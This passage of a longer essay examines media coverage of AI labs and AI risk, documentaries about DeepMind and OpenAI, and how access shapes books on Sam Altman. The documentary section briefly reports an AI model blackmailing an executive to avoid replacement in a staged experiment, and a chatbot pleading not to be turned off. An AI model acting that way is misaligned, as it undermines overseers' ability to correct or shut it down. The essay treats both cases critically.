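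That doesn't make the warnings false. Doctorow also dismisses superintelligence, arguing that adding computing power to a program that guesses words won't make it conscious, but the safety movement's argument about goals and resources doesn't require consciousness. His other forecasts also call for caution. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace With AI* (2026) reports that he expects no mass unemployment and thinks AI agents are unlikely to become as widespread as their promoters say, partly because companies won't want to expose their prices to agents. His views on who controls AI at work are much more convincing than his predictions about what AI will be able to do.

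### What the news actually covered

Researchers have tested some of these complaints by counting articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. A program searched sentences about AI for language about danger, such as warnings, risks and weapons. The share of articles with such language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

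Two people also read 400 of the sentences that contained danger language, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The sample contained only sentences that mentioned some danger, so these percentages don't show how much of all AI coverage was alarming. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular misuses, such as fraud, but vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the later sentences.

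Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find and classify the harms mentioned in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The model's classifications closely matched 300 of their own. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles mentioned social, economic or environmental harm, and 20% mentioned unsafe or failing AI systems, a category that includes both ordinary malfunctions and extinction.

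Concern about extinction therefore doesn't seem to have drawn attention away from other harms in the news, although it could still have done so in Congress or in research funding. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a much smaller study, also suggests this. It classified 16 of 74 Swedish articles as mainly about ethics and only 9 as mainly about risk, the category that included existential risk.

An outlet's politics may affect which AI dangers its readers hear about. In coverage of unsafe or failing systems, Allaham and colleagues found right-wing American outlets writing about AI annihilating humanity and left-wing ones writing about chatbots with flimsy safeguards. They illustrated this with quotations but didn't count the extinction stories, and only 5.8% of their American articles came from right-wing outlets, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

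Studies disagree about whether the press promotes AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concluded from several studies that industry largely leads the coverage. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen's *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal were mostly cautious in the year before generative AI took off. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports a similar finding for leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. The studies disagree partly because they chose different outlets. Vicsek and colleagues also found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, so quoting an outside expert may reduce the hype.

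Coverage of AI became more negative in 2026. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report by CARMA, a media-measurement firm that sells its analysis to public relations departments, evaluated 6,006 articles from the first half of the year. Positive coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%. Some of the change may come from the sample, which covered 45 countries and territories in 2026, compared with 37 the year before. The war between the United States and Iran also brought many more stories about military AI.

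The exact percentages depend heavily on the method. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and found that most were neutral, 18.3% were positive and 5.1% were negative. CARMA judged whole articles rather than headlines. Both found more positive than negative coverage in 2025, but comparing them supports few conclusions beyond that.

Coverage became more negative, but according to Sanchis, systems operating beyond human oversight went from being the leading risk in 2025 to trailing cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2026. AI risk as a whole has become routine news. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that it featured in 0.31% of Wall Street Journal articles in 2016 and 7.7% in 2025.

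None of these studies counted how often reporters called the concern sincere, hype or ideology. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, came closest to studying the argument itself, using newspaper articles, social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found that the main moral debate was whether to slow or speed up AI development, which people can discuss without deciding who is sincere.

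### How to tell the framings apart

Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) combines more than one of these views. It says that people who fear extinction "mean the words they use", and also that a powerful technology elite, some of them effective altruists, amplifies their warnings. A person can believe a warning, learn it from a close community and work for a company that profits from repeating it. It is therefore more useful to ask what each kind of evidence can show about a particular person or company than to choose one of the three views.

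One kind of evidence of sincerity is whether people held the belief before there was money in it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about dangerous AI when most researchers ignored them. Karnofsky wrote that there was little money or status in the subject when Open Philanthropy made it a priority in 2016. This makes it very unlikely that the movement's founders invented the fear to make money. It is weaker evidence about people who joined later. Mukobi, for example, was campaigning for animal welfare and at first found the idea of extinction by AI hard to believe. He says that rapid progress in AI changed his mind, and by then grants were available too. The grants may have affected which worried students could afford to keep working on the problem, without making any of them dishonest.

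Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity for people who arrived later. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Altman later apologised for its terms and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but Kokotajlo didn't know when he refused that he would keep his. His decision is strong evidence that he meant what he said about AI, though people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

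Private documents can show that people say different things in public and in private. Days after FTX collapsed, Kelsey Piper of Vox asked Bankman-Fried in private messages whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, and he agreed that a lot of it had. He later said that he had not expected her to publish the messages and had been referring to companies' empty gestures, not his charitable giving. So even a private admission can be ambiguous. Amodei's notes from OpenAI are clearer, because they record him demanding safety commitments before he had a company of his own to promote.

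Decisions where safety and profit conflict are the most informative evidence of whether a lab's safety concern is sincere. OpenAI reportedly gave its superalignment team less computing power than it had promised, which suggests that the company valued making the promise more than the team's work, whatever the team's researchers believed.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use suggested sincerity, but the public response has made such refusals harder to interpret, because the next company to refuse a government contract on principle will know that doing so can bring useful publicity. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* found that Anthropic received only 4% of coverage of AI companies in 2025 and that its emphasis on safety had won it little extra goodwill. In the first half of 2026, after its clashes with the government, its share was 17%, and Sanchis advised public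 relations staff to learn from its example.

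## What do the documentary films show, and who paid for them?

*The Thinking Game*, a documentary about Demis Hassabis and his lab, DeepMind, passed 200 million views in its first four weeks on YouTube, according to a post by Hassabis that Webull quoted. More people have probably watched part of it than have read all the books about AI companies combined. DeepMind owns the film, and Google reportedly paid for it.

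### A camera crew for DeepMind

Greg Kohs, the American director of *The Thinking Game*, first filmed at DeepMind in 2016. The lab was preparing AlphaGo, its program for playing the Chinese board game Go, for a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Hassabis asked Google Creative Lab, Google's in-house marketing and design group, if it could send a camera crew. Gary Krieg, who was at Creative Lab then and later produced the films, said in Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday* that the group trusted Kohs because he had worked for it before. The crew went to London a few weeks before the match to film the programmers' final preparations, and by their second day in Seoul they thought they had a feature film.

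Kohs had learned his trade at NFL Films, which makes films about American football. His job there was to find emotional moments away from the play, and he found plenty for *AlphaGo* (2017). The program beat Lee in four games out of five. In the second it made a move that commentators at first took for a mistake, and in the fourth Lee found a brilliant reply that led to its only defeat. Kohs gives a lot of attention to Lee's distress, and to Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo in private and then helped DeepMind test it. Millions of people watched the match live, so Google could not have changed the story much even if it had wanted to.

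Almost everything in *The Thinking Game* happened in private. After *AlphaGo*, DeepMind let Kohs stay. He told Ain't It Cool News that he had "full access to the lab" but couldn't tell one team what he had learned from another. Google says filming took five years. The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal article by Ben Cohen, says Kohs and Krieg worked among the researchers from 2018 to 2024. It also says Hassabis had asked Kohs how someone would document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project.

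The same newspaper reports that Google funded the production and kept the copyright. The copyright notice on Apple TV's page for *The Thinking Game* confirms the ownership, naming DeepMind Technologies Limited. The funding is less certain. When Google announced the YouTube release, it described the film as a look inside "our AI lab" and credited the team behind *AlphaGo*, but didn't say who had paid them. Google probably did, since one of its departments found the director and one of its subsidiaries owns the film.

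Viewers could rent or buy the film from February 2025, but it reached a very large audience only after Google put it on DeepMind's YouTube channel for free on 25 November. By mid-January it had nearly 300 million views, according to The Express Tribune. That figure calls for some caution because Google owns both YouTube and the film, and because YouTube counts a view long before the end of an 84-minute documentary and can also count people who see a video as an advertisement. But even if only one view in twenty was complete, people watched the whole film about 15 million times.

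### What Kohs recorded and what he left out

Kohs effectively starts with the founding of DeepMind in 2010 and follows the lab from simple video games through Go to AlphaFold, occasionally turning to Hassabis's earlier life. He includes a 1986 BBC interview in which Hassabis, aged nine, calls chess "a good thinking game". The interview is better evidence of what Hassabis was like as a child than the stories he tells as an adult.

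The climax is AlphaFold's success at CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, judged against shapes found by experiment. Hassabis then suggests running AlphaFold on every known protein and giving away the results, which DeepMind later did for about 200 million of them. Kohs filmed Hassabis making the suggestion, so viewers don't have to rely on anyone's memory, as readers of a reconstructed scene in a book do. They still can't tell what Hassabis had discussed beforehand, or how he would have behaved without the camera.

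The filmmakers' memories of their own work also differ. Kohs says they pinned up a card with a drawing of a medal within the first year, under the code name "ABBA", because solving the protein problem might win a Nobel Prize. Krieg recalls that nobody expected a Nobel when they began filming the AlphaFold team. Both accounts could be true, since Kohs may have added the card some months after filming began, but his version makes the ending sound more predictable than it was.

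Early on, Hassabis advised the filmmakers to "focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it". He probably meant that they should avoid technical detail, and Krieg thought it was good advice for storytellers. The advice also suits DeepMind, because its stated reasons for building AGI are admirable, whereas an account of how it does so would have to include Google's money and control.

Kohs was filming while DeepMind's founders were negotiating for more independence from Google, in talks that ended in 2021. Reviewers describing the film don't mention those talks, the safety board that met once, the founders' condition that Google keep the technology out of military use, or Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder. Film Review Daily's review of *The Thinking Game* lists twelve people who appear, including Hassabis's parents and his co-founder Shane Legg, but not Suleyman. Ain't It Cool News's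 interviewer wrote that Hassabis had founded the company with Legg and Peter Thiel, who was only an investor.

Film Review Daily's critic thought the film honest and never propagandist, but noted that Kohs stays out of the debate about how people might abuse AI. The critic also wrote that DeepMind's aim with AlphaFold was to create AGI "in its widest sense", which is wrong because AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules and can't do much else. The mistake is understandable, because Kohs uses AlphaFold as the triumphant end of a story about the pursuit of AGI, and viewers may conclude that the lab is much of the way to AGI.

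Critics who consider the film advertising have a better case than The Express Tribune allows. The Express Tribune calls the film "undeniably flattering" but says these critics "miss the point". A film can work as an advertisement even if everything in it is true, and Google made this one free to watch just as investors were regaining confidence in the company's AI.

### Films that set out to warn

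Elon Musk helped an earlier film, Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), find its audience by paying to let anyone stream it free for a weekend that April. The film covers driverless cars, autonomous weapons and political manipulation as well as superintelligence. Musk is its best-known interviewee, and he warns in it that a superintelligent AI could become an immortal dictator. He had already appeared in one of Paine's documentaries about electric cars, and he had left OpenAI's board two months before the free weekend. He had been voicing his fear of AI for years, so these connections don't make it insincere, but the person who paid for the free streaming appears in the film and had a history with the companies it discusses.

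Focus Features, a Hollywood distributor, released *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* in cinemas in March 2026. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026), a report from the premiere, says that the producers approached Roher, who at first refused. The team spoke to about 140 people and then interviewed more than 40 on camera.

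Roher was about to become a father, so he asks people whether they would have a child now. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Movie Review* describes the film's structure in detail. Roher begins with people who fear extinction, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and the safety researchers Jeffrey Ladish and Ajeya Cotra. Ladish explains Omohundro's argument about goals and resources in plain language. Roher is badly frightened and asks if there is any way to be optimistic.

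Technology enthusiasts such as Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, then promise Roher abundance. A third group, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, brings up deepfakes, inequality and the use of electricity and water. Tristan Harris next argues for a middle course between racing ahead and shutting everything down, and Roher visits the people who run the labs. After a false ending, he asks viewers to press their representatives for international cooperation.

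Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hassabis agreed to talk, but Mark Zuckerberg refused. Silverstein says Musk declined too, while Mowshowitz says Musk agreed and then became too busy.

### An easy interview

The conversation with Altman is friendly, and he and Roher congratulate each other on starting families. Altman says, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." According to Mowshowitz, Altman also admits that the whole situation is scary. In his questions about safety, Roher essentially asks why viewers should trust OpenAI with such a technology. Altman answers that the company releases its systems step by step and tests them, and that it can use its lead over competitors to make the systems safe.

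That answer needed a follow-up, because a lead makes AI safer only if the company is willing to give up some of it to be careful, and OpenAI had closed its superalignment team in May 2024. Altman's first child was born in February 2025, so he must have given the interview after the team closed and more than a year before the film came out. OpenAI's lead was much smaller by the time of the release, and Mowshowitz thought it unfair to claim a lead over Anthropic even when the interview took place.

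Amodei had a similarly easy interview. *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026) quotes him telling Roher, "You can't step in front of the train and stop it." Amodei runs one of the companies that set the pace of AI development, so an interviewer could reasonably have asked how much he had contributed to that pace.

Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* faulted the film for not examining its subject more critically and for including Gebru only briefly. Its reviewer preferred Karen Hao's book and contrasted the film with another 2026 documentary, *Ghost in the Machine*, which connects Silicon Valley's ideas to the history of eugenics. Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* gave the film four stars out of five as an introduction for ordinary viewers, though its critic found the animation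 cutesy.

Mowshowitz called the film "a brilliant piece of work", but agreed that Roher "did not grill the CEOs". He thought this was the right choice because Roher lacked the technical knowledge for harder questions and could learn more by keeping people talking. That is a fair defence of Roher's manner, but it doesn't explain why a production that talked to 140 people in advance couldn't prepare him with a few specific questions about the labs' own promises.

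Mowshowitz also reports praise from opposite sides of the debate, including from a member of Yudkowsky's institute and from the leading advocate of accelerating AI, who appears in the film under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Their praise suggests that Roher treated people fairly, but people usually like a film that gives them room to make their case. Mowshowitz shares the fear of extinction, and concluded from the optimists' section that they had no good arguments. The economist Robin Hanson replied that better arguments exist but nobody in the film made them. Yann LeCun, for example, had given Martin Ford a detailed rebuttal in 2018.

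Some of the film's most frightening lines are hard to check. Harris says he knows people working in AI who don't expect their children to reach high school. Viewers can see that he means it, but he is passing on the opinions of people he doesn't name. Silverstein mentions an AI system in the film that blackmailed a chief executive because it "feared" being replaced. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic's researchers invented the company, the executive and the incriminating emails to see what a model would do.

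### A double for Sam Altman

Adam Bhala Lough, whose series *Telemarketers* had received an Emmy nomination, wanted Sam Altman as the main interviewee for the film that became *Deepfaking Sam Altman*. He told Nolan (2026), in *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI*, that he chose Altman because he expected him to become as famous as Steve Jobs. Altman ignored months of emails and phone calls, so Lough hired an engineer in India to build "Sam Bot", a chatbot with a digital version of Altman's face and voice.

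Lough took the idea from OpenAI. In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded eerily like hers, after she had declined to voice the chatbot. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress and that it had never meant to imitate Johansson. Lough told Liedtke that the episode made him feel he had "license to do this because he did this to her". Lawyers in the film warn him about the risk. OpenAI didn't answer Liedtke's questions about the film or about why Altman had ignored the requests.

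In one scene the bot urges Lough not to turn it off, for the sake of "the greater good". Liedtke took this as showing that AI is inclined towards manipulation and self-preservation, but the scene is poor evidence of either, because chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of machines pleading for their lives, and Lough had built this one to be a character in his film. *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review*, on RogerEbert.com, found that parts of the documentary seemed scripted and acted. The bot's answers also don't reveal what Altman thinks. The unanswered emails do show how Altman treated one filmmaker, though he was more generous to Roher.

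### What cameras miss

In a statement on Elon University's page *‘The Thinking Game’ award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17*, Kohs says that much of the science went over his head, so he filmed "the furrowed brow of frustration" and "the bright eyes of excitement" instead. He could do this because DeepMind's researchers were in a room together waiting for a result, and a breakthrough happens on a particular day, when people cheer.

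Much of what matters in the history of AI labs looks dull on screen or happened where nobody was filming. A contract clause let Microsoft block a merger. DeepMind's safety board is important because it never met again, which left directors nothing to film. Hao found the workers who sorted violent text for OpenAI in Nairobi, far from the offices where visitors film the lab. Extinction is even harder to show because it hasn't happened, so Roher had to use animations, archive clips and his own expected baby to make it feel real.

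Film has an advantage over the books because anyone can rewatch a scene to check what was said, but nobody can replay a conversation reported in a book. For example, viewers of *The AI Doc* can settle a disagreement about whether Yudkowsky advises people not to have children. Liedtke writes that he does, while Mowshowitz says that Yudkowsky speaks only for himself and doesn't try to dissuade anyone.

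Luca Guadagnino's drama *Artificial* uses actors to stage the board's discussions before it fired Altman, because no camera recorded them. The film starts with the young Ilya Sutskever meeting Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. Amazon MGM Studios produced it but dropped it on 19 June 2026, according to Esquire Singapore's *Why a Movie About OpenAI’s Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* (2026). Variety's *Netflix, A24 and Focus Pass on Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial,’ Mubi Circles* noted that Amazon had recently become OpenAI's partner. Amazon said only that a different studio would serve the film better. Young (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie Artificial Gets First Teaser Trailer*, writes that Amazon reportedly dropped the film because it was darker than expected. Neon bought the film, which premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October, and plans to release it on Christmas Day. Cheshire (2026),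 in *NYFF 2026*, thought it arguably Guadagnino's best work, though he found the Elon Musk character cartoonish. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) was less enthusiastic. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, called Andrew Garfield's Altman "diabolical", and Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, was reminded of the crooked stockbroker in *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Cheshire called Garfield's character "a quasi-sociopath", which is close to what an unnamed board member told The New Yorker about the real Altman. Altman denies being dishonest, and the sworn testimony about his firing was much milder.

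## How does access shape what gets written?

The main works on the AI labs had very different amounts of *access*, meaning the interviews, office visits or documents that a lab or its leader chooses to give a reporter. Sam Altman, for example, ignored one filmmaker's emails for months and gave another a friendly interview, and he has been just as selective with authors.

| Work | Interviews | Did the main subject cooperate? | Private documents |
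|---|---|---|---|
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | Over 300, with about 260 people | No. OpenAI negotiated for almost six months, then refused | Correspondence, company memos and Slack messages |
| Hagey, *The Optimist* | More than 200 | Yes, Altman talked to her | None advertised |
| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | More than 30 hours with Hassabis, plus others | Yes | None advertised |
| Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* | More than 150 | Insiders at all three labs talked | Unpublished company documents and research memos |
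| Farrow and Marantz, The New Yorker | Over 100 people | Yes, Altman gave many interviews | Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes |

Hao's figures come from her book, as quoted by C-VILLE Weekly. Hagey's total comes from the publisher of *The Optimist* (2025), Mallaby's from the Council on Foreign Relations, and Roose's from NetGalley. The totals are hard to compare because Roose counts only insiders at the labs, whereas Hao also counts data workers, activists and staff at other companies. None of the totals shows how many people agreed to be named, which matters because readers can look up a named person's job and grudges.

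### Choosing the author

Hao's and Hagey's books both came out on 20 May 2025. Shortly beforehand, Altman posted that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about it, those by Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He wrote that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that these two were trying. He didn't name Hao. The post appears in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), a copy of Hao's interview with the technology site Mashable.

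Hao told Mashable that OpenAI had at first agreed to help her too. She warned the company that she would be critical but promised it every chance to respond. They discussed interviews for almost six months, during which she hesitated to contact employees herself. When she was running out of time, she began emailing them, and OpenAI then changed its mind. According to Deck, OpenAI's communications team also withdrew an invitation to interview staff at the San Francisco headquarters. Hao suspects that her emails annoyed the company and that, with other authors available, it no longer needed her.

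This is only Hao's account, and OpenAI may have guessed what she would write. But her experience shows how a company can influence a book before it grants or refuses access. An author who hopes for official interviews has a reason not to contact employees, and waiting leaves less time to find other sources. Hao came to wonder whether OpenAI had offered its cooperation as a "carrot" for that purpose.

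Vance must have looked like a safer choice. He wrote a bestselling biography of Elon Musk in 2015 and spent 14 years at Bloomberg, where technology leaders came to favour him. Smith (2025), in *Ashlee Vance launches media startup Core Memory*, quotes him as saying that much mainstream reporting on technology "feels like activism to me". In January 2025, Vance was working on the OpenAI book and had already sold the film rights. The book doesn't seem to have come out yet, so nobody can say what OpenAI gained by helping him.

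Hagey's book shows the limits of this strategy. Altman talked to her, and she still published the complaints from his first company and the most specific allegations behind his firing. Tim Wu's New York Times review, quoted by her publisher, called the book critical and "no hagiography". Altman's post also drew attention to Hao's book, which he disliked. Hao said many journalists contacted her because they now wanted to see what was in it.

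### Staying on good terms

Reporters who cover AI every week have more to lose than a book's author when a company stops talking to them, because they need its help regularly, while the author may need it only once. OpenAI stopped talking to Hao for three years after her 2020 profile.

It is hard to prove that fear of losing access changes an article, because the evidence would be a question the reporter didn't ask. Some well-known reporters have been able to criticise Altman and keep talking to him. Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who then hosted the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, had both written critically about him, but he still agreed to a live interview with them in 2025. In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton recalls Altman asking backstage for "interesting questions only". Altman added, "I don't strike first," and then, "But I do strike back." He was in a good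 mood, and hosts with a large audience can laugh off such a remark, but a freelance reporter couldn't be as sure of getting another interview.

OpenAI also meets reporters in groups. In August 2025 Altman, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had dinner with ten reporters at a San Francisco restaurant. Newton, one of the ten, wrote in Platformer that the executives answered nearly every question on the record, then made some off-the-record comments over dessert.

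The dinner was unusually open, and it is harder to flatter ten competing reporters than one. But all ten heard the same answers, so several articles about the dinner count as one source, and readers can't tell how the conversation over dessert affected what the reporters wrote. Newton usually pays his own way at work events, but that would have been awkward here, so he gave $200 to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

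### Thirty hours with one man

Long interviews can tilt a book even if the author is neither afraid nor charmed. After more than thirty hours with Hassabis, Mallaby would have heard the reasons for most of Hassabis's important decisions. He also spoke to rivals, mentors, business partners and the estranged co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, but if he gave each of them two hours, he would have understood their reasons far less well. An author with such uneven notes can easily make the main subject's choices look considered and everyone else's look like obstacles. This may be partly why Mallaby presents the founding of OpenAI in terms of how it affected Hassabis.

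Affection probably matters too. Most people warm to someone who is generous with their time, and reviewers thought that both Mallaby and Michael Lewis, who followed Sam Bankman-Fried before and after FTX collapsed, had grown too fond of their subjects. But sympathy doesn't necessarily make an author wrong. Roose spent several weeks among Anthropic's employees in 2023 and could see that they were frightened, which a critic could not have seen from the company's announcements.

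Readers can look for passages the subject would probably have preferred to leave out. Mallaby, for example, printed Suleyman's remark about how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees. A book that drew on thirty hours of interviews would be much more worrying if it included nothing like this.

### Who talks, and who can't

Some former colleagues talk to reporters to warn the public, and some because they lost a fight and want their version in print. The accounts of Altman rely heavily on people who left OpenAI after disagreeing with him, including the founders of Anthropic. These sources know the most about the quarrels because they took part in them. People who were content at OpenAI had less to tell and less reason to risk their jobs by talking to reporters.

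An author's reputation also affects who comes forward. When Hao contacted OpenAI employees for her book, she found that many had liked her 2020 profile. She told Democracy Now! that they wanted to talk to her because they trusted her to look beyond the executives' version of events. Their trust helped her report on a company that wouldn't cooperate, but it also means that many of her sources probably agreed with her already.

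Hao interviewed 90 current and former OpenAI employees, a number equal to about 12% of the company's staff in November 2023. That is a large group for a reporter to reach, but it wasn't a random sample. About 97% of the staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return that month. Some were surely thinking of their shares, but a history that draws mainly on his critics may still leave out why so many people wanted him back.

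Legal agreements keep other witnesses quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement, which Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, barred departing employees from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. When a former employee didn't reply, a reporter therefore couldn't tell whether they were loyal, uninterested or bound by a contract. After Piper's article, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

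Resentment leads some critics to talk to journalists, while contracts keep others quiet, and nobody knows which has the larger effect on these books. The two pressures also affect different people. Dario Amodei had his own company and could risk a quarrel with OpenAI, while a junior engineer whose savings were mostly in OpenAI shares could not.

A promise of anonymity persuades some sources to talk, but it also creates a bias against critics. An executive can praise the company by name, while a critic who still works there usually has to stay anonymous, which can make justified criticism look like gossip. Anonymity also protects sources who exaggerate, and readers can't tell them from careful ones.

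### Papers from one side

Documents don't fully avoid these problems, because somebody usually has to hand them over. Farrow and Marantz obtained Amodei's notes and Ilya Sutskever's memos, which make the case against Altman. OpenAI gave them the minutes of a disputed board vote, and the minutes supported OpenAI's version. An authentic document can still mislead if the reply to a message, or the next page of the notes, stays private.

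Sometimes reporters can't obtain a document because it was never written. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, an interview about the article, Farrow said people inside OpenAI felt that some things had deliberately been left undocumented. His main example was the law firm WilmerHale's inquiry after Altman's firing, which led to an 800-word press release. The firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, had led to published reports hundreds of pages long.

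Companies can have ordinary legal reasons for not putting such findings in writing, since an opponent in court might demand to see them. This restricts historians more than a refused interview does, because they can never obtain a report that wasn't written, while someone who refuses to talk in 2024 may agree in 2034.

Lawsuits can force both sides to disclose their files. A few months before the trial of Musk's case, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Mira Murati, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A column about the evidence, *Highlights musk v altman openai*, mentions that Sutskever owned $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman. Readers need that figure to judge his denial that he was worried about his shares when he changed sides.

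Court files are selective too, because lawyers ask for whatever helps their case. Musk's lawyers wanted to know whether Altman was honest and whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. They had little reason to ask how OpenAI's contractors treated workers in Nairobi, so the trial was much more useful for checking Hagey's book than the half of Hao's that takes place outside San Francisco.

### Money between labs and newsrooms

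In April 2026 OpenAI bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a talk show that streams live for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, came from startups rather than journalism, and they celebrate funding rounds by banging a giant gong, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026). Altman had been friendly with Coogan for more than a decade, since investing in his first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent.

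TBPN had only about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* gives the price as the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". At $200 million, OpenAI would have paid nearly $500 per follower or subscriber, so it was presumably paying for the kind of people who watch the show, who include founders, investors and executives. Guests have included Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg.

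OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN's hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions. But in the same announcement it said the hosts would also help with OpenAI's communications, and that TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, who had advised Altman during the November 2023 firing. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* adds that TBPN's advertising business will close, which makes the show much more dependent on OpenAI.

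Hays said he and his colleagues had sometimes criticised the industry, and Altman wrote that he didn't expect them "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). The hosts may not go easier on OpenAI, but they were already friendly interviewers, and they now work for one of the companies they cover.

Companies have long paid for flattering media. In the 1950s General Electric sponsored a radio and television series presented by Ronald Reagan, and in 2021 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a short-lived website called Future. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told NPR that such outlets advance their owners' goals, but that audiences may take them less seriously if they seem too controlled. Historians will still be able to use TBPN's recordings to learn how executives talked among friends, as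 long as they check whether each interview took place before or after the sale.

OpenAI also has business deals with many of the publishers whose reporters cover it. Since 2023 it has paid to use material from the Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp, The Atlantic, Condé Nast and others. News Corp owns The Wall Street Journal, where Hagey works and published her account of the firing. The Atlantic ran an excerpt from Hao's book, and Condé Nast owns The New Yorker. The Journal, The Atlantic and The New Yorker all published damaging articles about Altman after these deals, so the deals didn't stop them from criticizing him. Outsiders can't tell whether other editors decided against assigning such articles.

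Other publishers are suing OpenAI. The New York Times sued it and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission to build their systems. The companies say this was lawful. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, filed a similar lawsuit in April 2025, a month before Mashable published its sympathetic interview with Hao. Mashable disclosed the lawsuit at the end of the interview. Roose has since left The New York Times for The Atlantic, which has a deal with OpenAI.

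Reporters rarely benefit personally from such a deal or lawsuit, so the effect on any one article is probably small. Disclosures at least let readers judge for themselves, but they usually accompany an article or broadcast. Readers who find the same reporting in a book or another site's summary may never see them.

### Writing without access

When a company refuses to cooperate with an author, the author has no access to lose but has to rely more on former employees and critics. Hao's sources included current OpenAI employees, but nobody who could explain the company's decisions on its behalf. She told Mashable that OpenAI's refusal made it harder to reflect the company's perspective accurately. She also thinks it improved the book, because she reported more aggressively as a result.

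Comparing Hao's book with Hagey's is the closest thing to an experiment on access, because Altman helped Hagey and refused to help Hao. Transformer found that Hao nonetheless corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, both books also describe how people at Loopt, Altman's first company, distrusted him.

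The agreement is good evidence that access didn't determine what either author concluded about Altman's honesty. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because they probably interviewed many of the same people. Access had more effect on what else the books covered. Hagey could include Altman's own memories of his childhood, while Hao spent much of her book on people OpenAI would never have introduced her to.

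Altman took a bigger risk with The New Yorker. He gave Farrow and Marantz numerous interviews. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* gave him credit for that, but the New Yorker article did more damage than either book. The interviews also helped him, because the article includes his denials and readers can see exactly what he disputes.

### Testing a disputed scene

When accounts of a scene conflict, readers can ask who was present, who would gain from each version, whether any document records it, and whether a second author has independently confirmed it. Altman's departure from Y Combinator is a good practice case, because Paul Graham has publicly disputed The New Yorker's account of it.

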